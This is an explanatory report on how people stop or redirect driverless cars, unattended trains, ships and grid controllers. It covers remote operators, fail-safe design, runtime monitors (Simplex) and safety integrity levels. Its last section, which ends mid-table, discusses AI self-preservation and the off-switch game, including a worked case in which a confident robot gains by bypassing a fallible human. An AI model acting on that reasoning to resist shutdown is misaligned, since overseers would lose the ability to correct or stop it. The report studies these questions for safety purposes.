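# Automated transport, policing and infrastructure when people cannot override them

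## How people are meant to stop or redirect automated machines, and how that can fail

An automated machine carries out a physical task, such as driving a car, running a metro line or balancing an electricity grid, without a person directing each movement. An override is any means by which a person stops, redirects or takes over such a machine. Examples include a brake handle, a phone call to a company that can send its cars elsewhere, and a pair of cutters used on a battery cable. Older machines usually had an operator within reach of the controls, but many newer ones have nobody on board, and the person who wants to stop them may be on the pavement or in a control room in another country.

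Waymo is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. According to its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for police and fire crews, its cars will not drive themselves while any door is open, so anyone who can open a door can keep a stationary car where it is. Moving a car is harder, because in autonomous mode the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button do not respond to a person in the driver's seat. An officer must first contact Waymo's staff, through a hotline, a QR code on the window or a button on the steering wheel, and ask them to authorise manual mode. If the car still will not switch off, the crew can cut the cables of its 12-volt battery, but nobody can then shift the car out of Park.

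Police in Austin, Texas, used this procedure in March 2026, when a Waymo stopped sideways across a road during a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives the timings from a bystander's video. An officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned the QR code. He got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later, then took nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo, to disengage the system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo put the whole episode at under three minutes, but the ambulance had to look for another route.

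### Where an order enters the machine

Driverless cars, unattended trains and grid controllers all work in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own state. Software uses the measurements to estimate what is around the machine and choose the next action. Motors, brakes or switches carry it out, and the sensors measure the result.

People can intervene at any point in this loop. A traffic officer's hand signal reaches the software through the sensors, so it works only if the software recognises it. A message from a control room arrives at the decision stage, where the software may weigh it against other information. Cutting a cable acts on the machinery directly, whatever the software has computed. Overrides that bypass the software are therefore more dependable but cruder. For example, cutting a cable can immobilise a car but cannot steer it out of an ambulance's way.

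### Who holds authority

The person with legal authority over a machine is often not the person who can stop it. The Austin officer had the right to clear the road but still needed the company's permission to change gear. California has since added a way to redirect vehicles through the company. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that a manufacturer that receives an official message must direct its fleet to leave and avoid an area within two minutes, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels a mile.

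The usual scale for road vehicles has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. From Level 0 to Level 2 a human drives, with increasing help. At Level 3 the system drives, and a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system drives without a person on standby within set conditions, such as a mapped district, and stops the vehicle itself when it cannot continue. A Level 5 system does the same without those conditions. Driverless taxis and trucks are Level 4. The levels describe the role designers expect the person and the system to play, which may differ from what they do, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on still counts as the driver.

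Railways classify trains by grade of automation. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, adopts the international grades in its *Goal-setting Principles*, where reliance on staff falls as the grade rises. At Grades 0 and 1 a driver runs the train. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes Grades 2 and 3. At Grade 2 the train drives and stops itself, but a driver in the cab starts it, watches the track and can take over. At Grade 3 there is no driver, but an attendant on board can take control in an emergency. Grade 4 trains carry no staff, so the override rests with a control centre.

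For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, has used four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automated functions, a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship without one, and a ship that makes its own decisions. The agency's new code for autonomous cargo ships took effect in July 2026 and is voluntary for now. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times under the code, even ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). A master ashore still needs a working data link to intervene.

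Police robots have no comparable scale. The familiar bomb-disposal robot moves only while an officer drives it by remote control. For machines that patrol or run infrastructure by themselves, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts human oversight into four modes. In the first, a person approves each important action beforehand, as when engineers restore service after a blackout. In the second, which the paper describes for surveillance robots, a person watches and can interrupt. In the third, used in crises, people set the goals and limits within which the machine works. In the fourth, nobody takes part in routine decisions. Balancing load on a grid, for example, can require action within milliseconds, too fast for a person to veto, so engineers have to build limits into the design.

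These scales measure how little help a machine needs. None of them measures how well a person can override it.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The phrase "remote operator" covers two jobs. In remote assistance, a distant person answers queries from the vehicle or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. Under SAE International's road vehicle standard, *J3016* (2021), a remote driver may overrule the automated system, whereas a remote assistant supplies information or advice.

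In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies what their staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely." May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo said its agents wait in a pool for cars to send requests and do not watch the cars. The software resolves most requests before anyone answers. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

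Unlike the other companies, Tesla said in its reply that its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort. They may do so once the car has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has built a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

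Delay on the data link matters far more for driving a car remotely than for advising one that has stopped. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over three in 250. A remote driver would notice that difference, but someone advising a stationary car would not, since reading the scene and answering takes seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the delays as a serious risk and cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

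Losing the link altogether is a harder problem. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car, while the car's own system is outside the conditions it was built for. The operator and the system were each other's backup, so unless the designers have provided another, neither can bring the car to a proper stop.

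### An override as a chain of six steps

An override succeeds only if six steps happen in order. Each item below gives one way a step can fail while the others work, using the example of a driverless delivery van heading down a street where firefighters have just laid a hose across the road.

1. Someone notices the problem. The van's remote staff see its cameras only when the van asks for help, and it does not ask, because its software has classified the hose as a painted line.
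2. Someone decides to act. A firefighter sees the van coming and assumes that it will stop by itself for a fire engine.
3. That person reaches a control. The firefighter calls the company's hotline and waits behind callers with other vans in other streets.
4. The command arrives. A remote worker presses "stop", but the fire has cut power to the nearest phone mast.
5. The machine accepts the command. The message gets through late, and the van's software discards it as expired, a check that exists to keep intruders from replaying old commands.
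6. The machine physically responds in time. The van brakes on wet tarmac and comes to rest four metres beyond the hose.

A chain like this is less reliable than any single step in it. If each step worked 95 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 74 times in 100. In practice, the steps are seldom independent. A fire that brings down the phone mast also fills the hotline with calls, so the override is most likely to fail when many people need it. Delays also add up, and in Austin most of the delay came from reaching a control and getting the car to accept it.

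### Four reasons a machine does not respond

If a passer-by films the van driving over the hose after someone has ordered it to stop, a viewer can't tell from the video which of four explanations is correct.

An automated van may fail to follow an order for several reasons. The link may be down, so the order never arrives. The software may not recognise the order, as when a camera captures a firefighter's raised palm but the software labels her a pedestrian. The van may recognise the order but be unable to carry it out because a brake line has failed. Or it may recognise the order, have working brakes, and still select another action.

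Only the fourth explanation resembles the popular picture of a disobedient machine, and even then, engineers usually designed the machine to refuse. Aurora, May Mobility, Waymo and Zoox all build vehicles that decline remote advice when the software computes that following it would be unsafe. Waymo has published a video of a car delaying a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path. An AI system that resisted an order because stopping would interfere with its goal would also fall under this explanation, but identifying such a case would require different evidence, namely records of what the software computed and tests in which only the order changes.

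A filter on orders can also let a bad one through. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office uses the case to question the industry's assurance that its vehicles ignore dangerous advice. This one incident shows that the filter can fail, but not how often. Designers have to weigh the risk that a machine will follow a mistaken order against the risk that it will reject a good one.

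### Which machines learn

Much of the public worry about overrides concerns machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Driverless cars depend on it, especially to recognise what their sensors detect. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that novel situations with high uncertainty are "precisely where machine learning is at its worst." An unusual order from a stranger at a chaotic scene is one such situation.

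Many unattended trains do not use machine learning to drive. They rely on communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio and conventional software works out how far each may safely go. These trains can still fail to stop because of a broken wire or a coding mistake, but they have no learned behaviour that could conflict with an order to stop. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the international arm of the Paris metro operator, places AI in supervision and maintenance. Remotely driven police robots also need no machine learning to move. In infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen find AI mostly in monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support, and they point to international guidance on placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. Autonomous ships differ by design in their use of machine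 learning.

### How many there are

According to its reply to Markey, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US cities in February 2026 and had passed 20 million rides in total. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage, though the April 2026 rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) opened the state to heavy ones. Unattended metros are the most mature of these systems, with more than 2,300 kilometres of line worldwide, about 1,000 of them in China, by RATP Dev's count. A separate industry count, in Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, put the total at 1,686 kilometres in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. There are still few crewless ships.

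### What kinds of evidence exist

Engineering theory can show that a design will stop safely under certain assumptions, but that conclusion may be wrong if the assumptions are. Several members of Brettin's group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link and brakes in a straight line on a city street. They judged this unsafe, but that judgement depends on the braking rates and reaction times they assumed for the driver behind. Researchers design tests of AI models to provoke a refusal, so a positive result shows that the behaviour can occur but gives little evidence of how often it would. Experiments on human supervisors mostly use simulators, where volunteers expect something to go wrong soon, unlike a night-shift worker in a control room.

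Accident investigators reconstruct single events in great detail, but they open a file only after harm or a near miss, so their records leave out overrides that worked. News coverage also overrepresents failures, because bystanders film cars that block ambulances rather than cars that pull over.

Fleet records could supply the missing figure, the number of orders given for each one that failed. But the companies hold those records, and all seven refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests would mean little because its cars settle most of them unaided. That objection is fair for the raw count but much weaker for the other figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. Laws and standards set out only what ought to exist. California's two-minute rule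 shows what the state demands of a fleet operator, but only a timed drill or a real emergency will show whether the cars leave in time.

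## Engineering theory: safe states, backup controllers and independent stops

Designers of automated machines must assume that at some point nobody will be able to intervene, so they decide in advance what the machine will do by itself. Their methods come from railways, aircraft and chemical plants, and most predate the use of machine learning in vehicles.

### Hazard analysis and safe states

Design starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what the machine could do wrong. They usually take each function and consider what happens if it is absent, wrong, early or late. For example, a delivery van could run through a crossing if its brakes don't act, or be hit from behind by a lorry if they act when they shouldn't. The team rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how often the van is in a situation where it could occur. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for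 faults in electrical and electronic systems, adds a rating for controllability, meaning the chance that the driver or somebody else can still avoid the harm. That chance falls when nobody is at the wheel, so the van's own safeguards have to be better.

For each hazard, engineers choose a safe state for the machine to reach. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a lift, that usually means standing still with the brakes clamped, but an aeroplane in the air has to keep flying until it can land.

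A related term for road vehicles is the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. The draft of ISO 21448 that Stolte and colleagues examined equates this with a safe state, whereas ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, because a minimal risk condition is whatever condition the vehicle's safety mechanisms leave it in. For example, a car that has stopped in the fast lane because it could get no further is in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

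### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a fault, a fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a safe state. A fail-operational system continues at full performance, while a fail-degraded system continues at reduced performance. A fail-unsafe system cannot stay in a safe state.

Stolte and colleagues apply these terms to a car with electronic steering, in which two motors move the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and goes limp, the motor has failed safe, but the effect on the car depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B can turn the wheels only weakly, but well enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the steering is fail-unsafe. Fail-operational designs need spare capacity, which adds cost and weight, so engineers tend to reserve them for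 functions that a machine cannot lose while moving.

Each of these labels holds only for the faults that the designers considered. Car makers regularly assume that one fault occurs at a time, but a machine with 30 possible faults has 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations overall. Stolte and colleagues call knowing all the combinations "challenging to say the least," and a single one that nobody considered is enough to make the label wrong for the whole system.

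### Dead-man devices, watchdogs and emergency stops

The oldest safeguard against a missing operator is the dead-man device, a handle or pedal that a train driver must hold down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. But a slumped driver can keep a pedal pressed, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm at intervals and stops the train if the driver does not respond.

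A watchdog timer does the same job for software. It is a counter, often on a separate circuit, that runs down from, say, 100 milliseconds. Working software resets it on every cycle. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. A watchdog cannot detect software that is running but wrong. A program that steers a van towards a wall will go on resetting the timer. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes two kinds of check, one for missing "heartbeat" signals and one for data outside a reasonable range.

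A lost-link timeout extends the idea to the connection with a control room. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the vehicle treats the connection as lost and starts its fallback. A short timeout makes the vehicle stop for every brief gap in mobile coverage, while a long one lets it travel further before reacting to a real loss.

A hard-wired emergency stop needs no software. The machine can run only while current flows through a circuit, and pressing the red button breaks that circuit. A cut cable, a loose plug or a power failure does the same, so the most common faults stop the machine. Some emergency stops cut the power at once. Others brake the machine in a controlled way before cutting the power, which suits machinery that would otherwise coast or drop a load.

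This protection works only if someone has chosen the right response to a break in every relevant wire. In Yokohama in 2019, an unattended train ran backwards into a buffer after a wire broke. A radio stop button needs a receiver that stops the machine when it gets no signal. A system with such a button can still fail. In Tasmania in 2018, a driver on the ground could not stop a runaway remote-controlled train.

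### How far a machine travels after losing its link

A remotely driven car travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 miles per hour) with a lost-link timeout of two seconds covers 58 metres after losing the link before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs about another 140 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 841 ÷ 6). The car therefore stops about 198 metres from where it lost the link, nearly 12 seconds later.

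A loaded freight train and a large ship take far longer to stop. The figures below assume that the train brakes at 0.2 metres per second squared. They also assume that the ship is 300 metres long and, with its engine full astern, stops in 15 times its own length, the usual limit in the International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards.

| Machine | Speed | Distance in a 2-second timeout | Braking distance | Total |
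|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29 m/s | 58 m | 140 m | 198 m |
| Loaded freight train | 25 m/s | 50 m | 1,560 m | 1,610 m |
| Large ship | 8 m/s | 16 m | 4,500 m | 4,516 m |

The timeout accounts for 29% of the car's total distance, 3% of the train's and less than 0.5% of the ship's. Shortening it by a second would save a car 29 metres, which could prevent a collision. A ship could wait a minute for its link to return and add only about a tenth to its stopping distance. For trains and ships, detecting the danger early matters more than shortening the timeout, because an order to stop may already be too late by the time the obstacle is in plain view.

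### When standing still is the hazard

The calculation assumes that stopping is the right thing to do. On a motorway, a driver approaching the stationary car from behind at 29 metres per second needs about 114 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared. The driver can easily stop in time on a straight road in daylight, but may not be able to in fog or just over the crest of a hill. In a tunnel, a burning train that stops between stations traps its passengers in smoke, so operators generally prefer to run it on to the next station if it can still move. A ship needs water flowing past its rudder to steer, so if it stops in a narrow channel it loses most of its steering, and wind and current can push it aground or across the path of other ships.

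Kröger and Brettin (2026) consider in *Automated vehicles* what should happen after a privately owned automated car has reached its minimal risk condition. They find that most research and regulation ends when the car stops. European Union rules allow a car to leave that condition only once checks by the car or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The rules give no procedure for a car whose fault remains, or for one that can still drive after losing one of its two power supplies but no longer has a backup.

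In that situation, the remote operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or let it drive, still impaired, to a safer place. There is strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, but moving it can make things worse. The connection may drop halfway, the faulty part may make the car swerve into another lane, or the movement may surprise drivers who have started to steer around it. On the hard shoulder, leaving the car is often safer. Even one that has recovered completely may be safer staying there, since it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. These comparisons rest on judgement, as Kröger and Brettin's risk rankings are illustrative and use no measured values.

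Sometimes an operator will have only unacceptable options. Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with this before the journey starts, perhaps by not letting an automated car drive itself on roads where its only available stop would be unacceptable, even if it can handle the driving. That would shrink the area in which such cars could operate, possibly by a lot, since many fast roads have no hard shoulder.

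Brettin and colleagues propose nearly the same rule for remote driving. They would let a person drive a car remotely only where the car could, without any connection, carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that takes it to a minimal risk condition. A dedicated onboard system would perform the manoeuvre. It would have to work in places that the automated driving system cannot handle, such as roadworks, but it would only need to stop the car acceptably, not complete the trip.

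The proposal requires proof that the car can stop itself rather than proof that the link is reliable. A company can test a stopping system, but it cannot guarantee a mobile connection because it does not control masts or network traffic. Existing standards do not settle the matter. The road vehicle standard J3016 excludes loss of the remote link from its account of how a vehicle falls back to a minimal risk condition. A British guide, BSI Flex 1886, requires the vehicle to be able to stop itself safely when the link fails, but describes how to do so as a matter for research. ISO 23793-1 treats the stopping manoeuvre as part of the automated driving system, which conflicts with the idea of a separate stopping system.

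Companies often present remote driving as a way to rescue a car from any situation its software cannot manage. The drawback of this rule is that remote driving could not always do that, because some of those situations would also defeat the stopping system. Brettin and colleagues accept this limit but leave open exceptions for emergencies, such as a rescue during a natural disaster. They support the proposal with a worked example, not road trials.

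They also describe the free corridor method, an alternative from other researchers, in which a remotely driven car proceeds only while the road ahead is clear for the distance it would need to brake. The car in the calculation above would need 198 metres of empty road ahead at all times, which is realistic on a quiet road but not in ordinary motorway traffic.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

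In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student by radio three times to recover. The radio link was working, but the unconscious student could not obey. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

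That system is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a controller that engineers cannot fully verify and takes over when the machine nears a safety limit. In the F-16 the unverified controller was a person, but it could equally be a neural network. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller, which does the job well but without guarantees, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In each control cycle, many times a second, it works like this:

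1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor calculates what state the machine would be in a moment later if it followed the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the monitor switches control to the backup.
5. The backup keeps control until a set release condition holds, for example that the machine is clear of the danger.

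The method depends on the third step. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no command can prevent a crash. The safe states are those from which the car can still stop. If the car is *d* metres from the wall and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its speed *v* must satisfy *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car 50 metres from the wall may do at most 17 metres per second. The monitor has to switch before the car crosses that boundary, with a margin for delays and measurement errors.

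Engineers can work out all the safe states of a simple machine beforehand and store them. This isn't possible for a complicated machine, so in each cycle the monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre and checks that it ends in a state where the machine can remain indefinitely. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The simulation can be no more accurate than the forecast it uses, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

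The classic approach requires engineers to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace that proof. The backup proposes a complete escape path, and the monitor checks it. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

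Returning control to the main controller is harder than taking it away. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. A driverless taxi whose backup can only stop would then block the road until somebody collected it. If the monitor returns control too readily, the machine may switch back and forth between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues return control under set conditions and use the episode to retrain the neural network that proposed the unsafe action.

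False alarms can remove the protection altogether by leading pilots to switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to do this with the F-16 system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they felt comfortable with, and used the results to set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. A conscious pilot can still interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

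These guarantees cover physical limits that engineers can write as equations, such as height above terrain, but a city street has few such limits. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a Simplex design on a laboratory pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They could calculate the pendulum's safe states, but no set of equations covered every dangerous situation for the rover, so they used simple limits of the kind that cap speed and keep a distance from obstacles. Both prototypes handled the neural network's unsafe behaviour. But a monitor with limits like these has no rules about a fire hose or a police officer's raised hand unless designers add them, and recognising either requires the kind of learned software that the monitor is meant to guard against.

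Runtime assurance could still make human orders more dependable. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which a supervisor can trigger the backup manually. A stop order that goes straight to the switch bypasses the advanced controller, so nothing that controller has learned can affect the outcome. This works only if the advanced controller cannot interfere with the switch, the backup or the brakes. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines and gave the safety functions sole control of sensing and actuation. However, both virtual machines ran on one chip, so a chip failure could affect both.

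### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when needed, covers how reliable a stop has to be. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Versions of it govern, for example, the safety instrumented systems that shut down chemical plants. The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The software company itemis and the equipment maker PR electronics publish the same bands, and the table restates them in everyday terms. A "demand" is an occasion when the safety function has to act. The table's first measure applies to functions with no more than about one demand a year, and the second to those in frequent or constant use.

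| Level | Rare use: average chance of failing on demand | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure per unit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

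If a car in constant use has a dangerous failure once every 114 years on average, a fleet of 3,000 such cars will have one about every two weeks.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) explains that, for rarely used functions, regular tests and automatic self-checks lower the calculated chance of failure. Suppose the relay that cuts power to a machine's motors develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. The chance of a fault in any year is 2%, and a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The relay is therefore out of order about 1% of the time, so it will fail to cut the power about one time in 100 when needed. Testing it twice a year would halve that figure, provided the test finds every fault.

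The bands apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A mistake in the software or specification is not random, because it has the same effect every time the triggering situation arises. As itemis points out, a probability gives little information about such faults. IEC 61508 addresses them by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write and check the system. A high integrity level therefore reflects both a calculated failure rate and a judgement that people worked carefully.

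### Why two stops are less than twice as good

Engineers often install two devices when one isn't reliable enough. Suppose a driverless shuttle has two separate stop channels, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 demands (100 × 100). Together, these two SIL 1 channels would then reach the failure rate of SIL 3.

But some events disable both channels at once. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, calls this a common-cause failure in the glossary of *Functional Safety in the Process Industry*. Water may get into a cabinet that houses both relays, or one technician may wire both wrongly. In a draft of Part 6 of the standard, the IEC (1997) allowed for such events with a number called beta, the share of failures that affect both channels together.

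With a beta of 10%, each channel's failure probability of 0.01 splits into 0.001 that it shares with the other channel and 0.009 that is its own. The chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Adding the shared 0.001 gives 0.001081, or about once in 930 demands. The pair is more than ten times as likely to fail as it would be with full independence, and it drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared causes, so a third identical channel would improve the result only to about once in 1,000.

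Even the maintenance schedule can link two channels. If technicians test both relays on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The chance that both are broken at once then rises from 1 in 10,000, the figure for independent failures, to about 1 in 7,500. Alternating the tests removes this effect and costs almost nothing.

Adding backup equipment of a different design helps more than adding copies of the same equipment. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, where experience showed that adding identical equipment could not achieve extremely low failure rates. As a remedy, they give the example of an emergency power system with diesel generators of different designs. A vehicle might similarly have one stop channel that goes through software and another that is purely electrical, each with its own power supply.

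No calculation can show the value of beta for a particular machine in service. The 1997 draft provides tables for estimating it from features of the design, but the estimate is limited by the designers' knowledge of what the channels share. Field records could test the estimate, but slowly. An operator would expect one double failure in 10,000 genuine demands if the channels were independent, and about eleven if a tenth of failures had a shared cause. A fleet of 1,000 machines that each needed the stop once a year would take ten years to produce that many demands.

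### What learned components change

Nesti and colleagues explain why neural networks are hard to fit into these methods. A network can fail on objects missing from its training data. Small, deliberate changes to a scene, such as a printed patch, can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence. The graphics processors that run it are fast on average, but their timing varies, and a safety calculation must use the longest possible delay. These problems are not random hardware failures, so the integrity-level bands do not cover them.

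Redundancy also loses much of its value. Two copies of the same network that receive the same image will make the same mistake. For errors of this kind beta is close to 100%, so the second copy adds almost nothing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that duplicating computing hardware and software does not protect against the design faults common in learned components. It proposes combining different algorithms or sensors, and it applies the Simplex idea to perception, letting the learned and safety-checked parts exchange more information than earlier versions allowed. Designers who use such an exchange have to show that it cannot carry an error from the learned part into the safety-checked part.

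*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The model may propose actions, but the system carries them out only if the monitor allows it, so some safety claims can hold even if the model is wrong. The backup controller can be less capable than the model. This suits a machine that can simply stop, but is much less suitable for one that has to keep going, because a simple controller may be unable to clear a tunnel or hold a ship in a channel.

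Standards bodies have responded by widening what counts as a safety problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when software mistakes a fire hose for a painted line. Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then use analysis and testing to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data and their monitoring after release. For AI systems more broadly, Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that they can do so.

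UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The standard lists topics the argument must address but sets no pass mark. Companies must also choose indicators that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the product is in use. If a safety case assumes that a car loses its link for more than two seconds once in 10,000 miles, the company should count how often that happens. A safety case suits learned components better than a failure band does, because nobody has to invent a probability for an unknown error. Its weakness is that the argument's quality depends on who writes it and how critically others examine it.

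All of these approaches need a list of what could go wrong, and no method can prove such a list complete. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for an automated car to make a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to violent passengers, and stated that the list might have gaps. One entry covers combinations of events "beyond imagination". In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they then traced what could follow from five of the reasons. The car stopped as intended in most sequences, but in some it would have driven on in breach of traffic rules or under conditions it was not designed for. This led them to ask whether somebody outside the car needs to monitor it continuously.

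## Why an AI system might not follow an order to stop: models and tests

A person monitoring an automated machine from outside can help only if the machine responds to orders. AI researchers have studied how properly working software might not follow an order to stop because stopping would keep it from reaching its goal.

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that self-preservation follows from almost any other goal, because a machine that is off cannot achieve it. In the words of Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument applies to any coffee-fetching robot that can predict that a press of the switch would leave the coffee unfetched and has some way to prevent the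 press, even if it does not fear death. Some researchers have taken the opposite view, that no machine would resist being turned off unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it does not know how good the action would be for her. It picks the option with the highest expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Being off has a value of zero.

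Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an expected 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Waiting is best because her decision reflects information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot sees some chance of both a good and a bad outcome.

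Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Acting at once yields 10, while waiting yields 0.9 × 10, or 9, on average, because she stops a good action one time in ten. The robot therefore does better by bypassing her. The table also includes a robot that is confident but not certain.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
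|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
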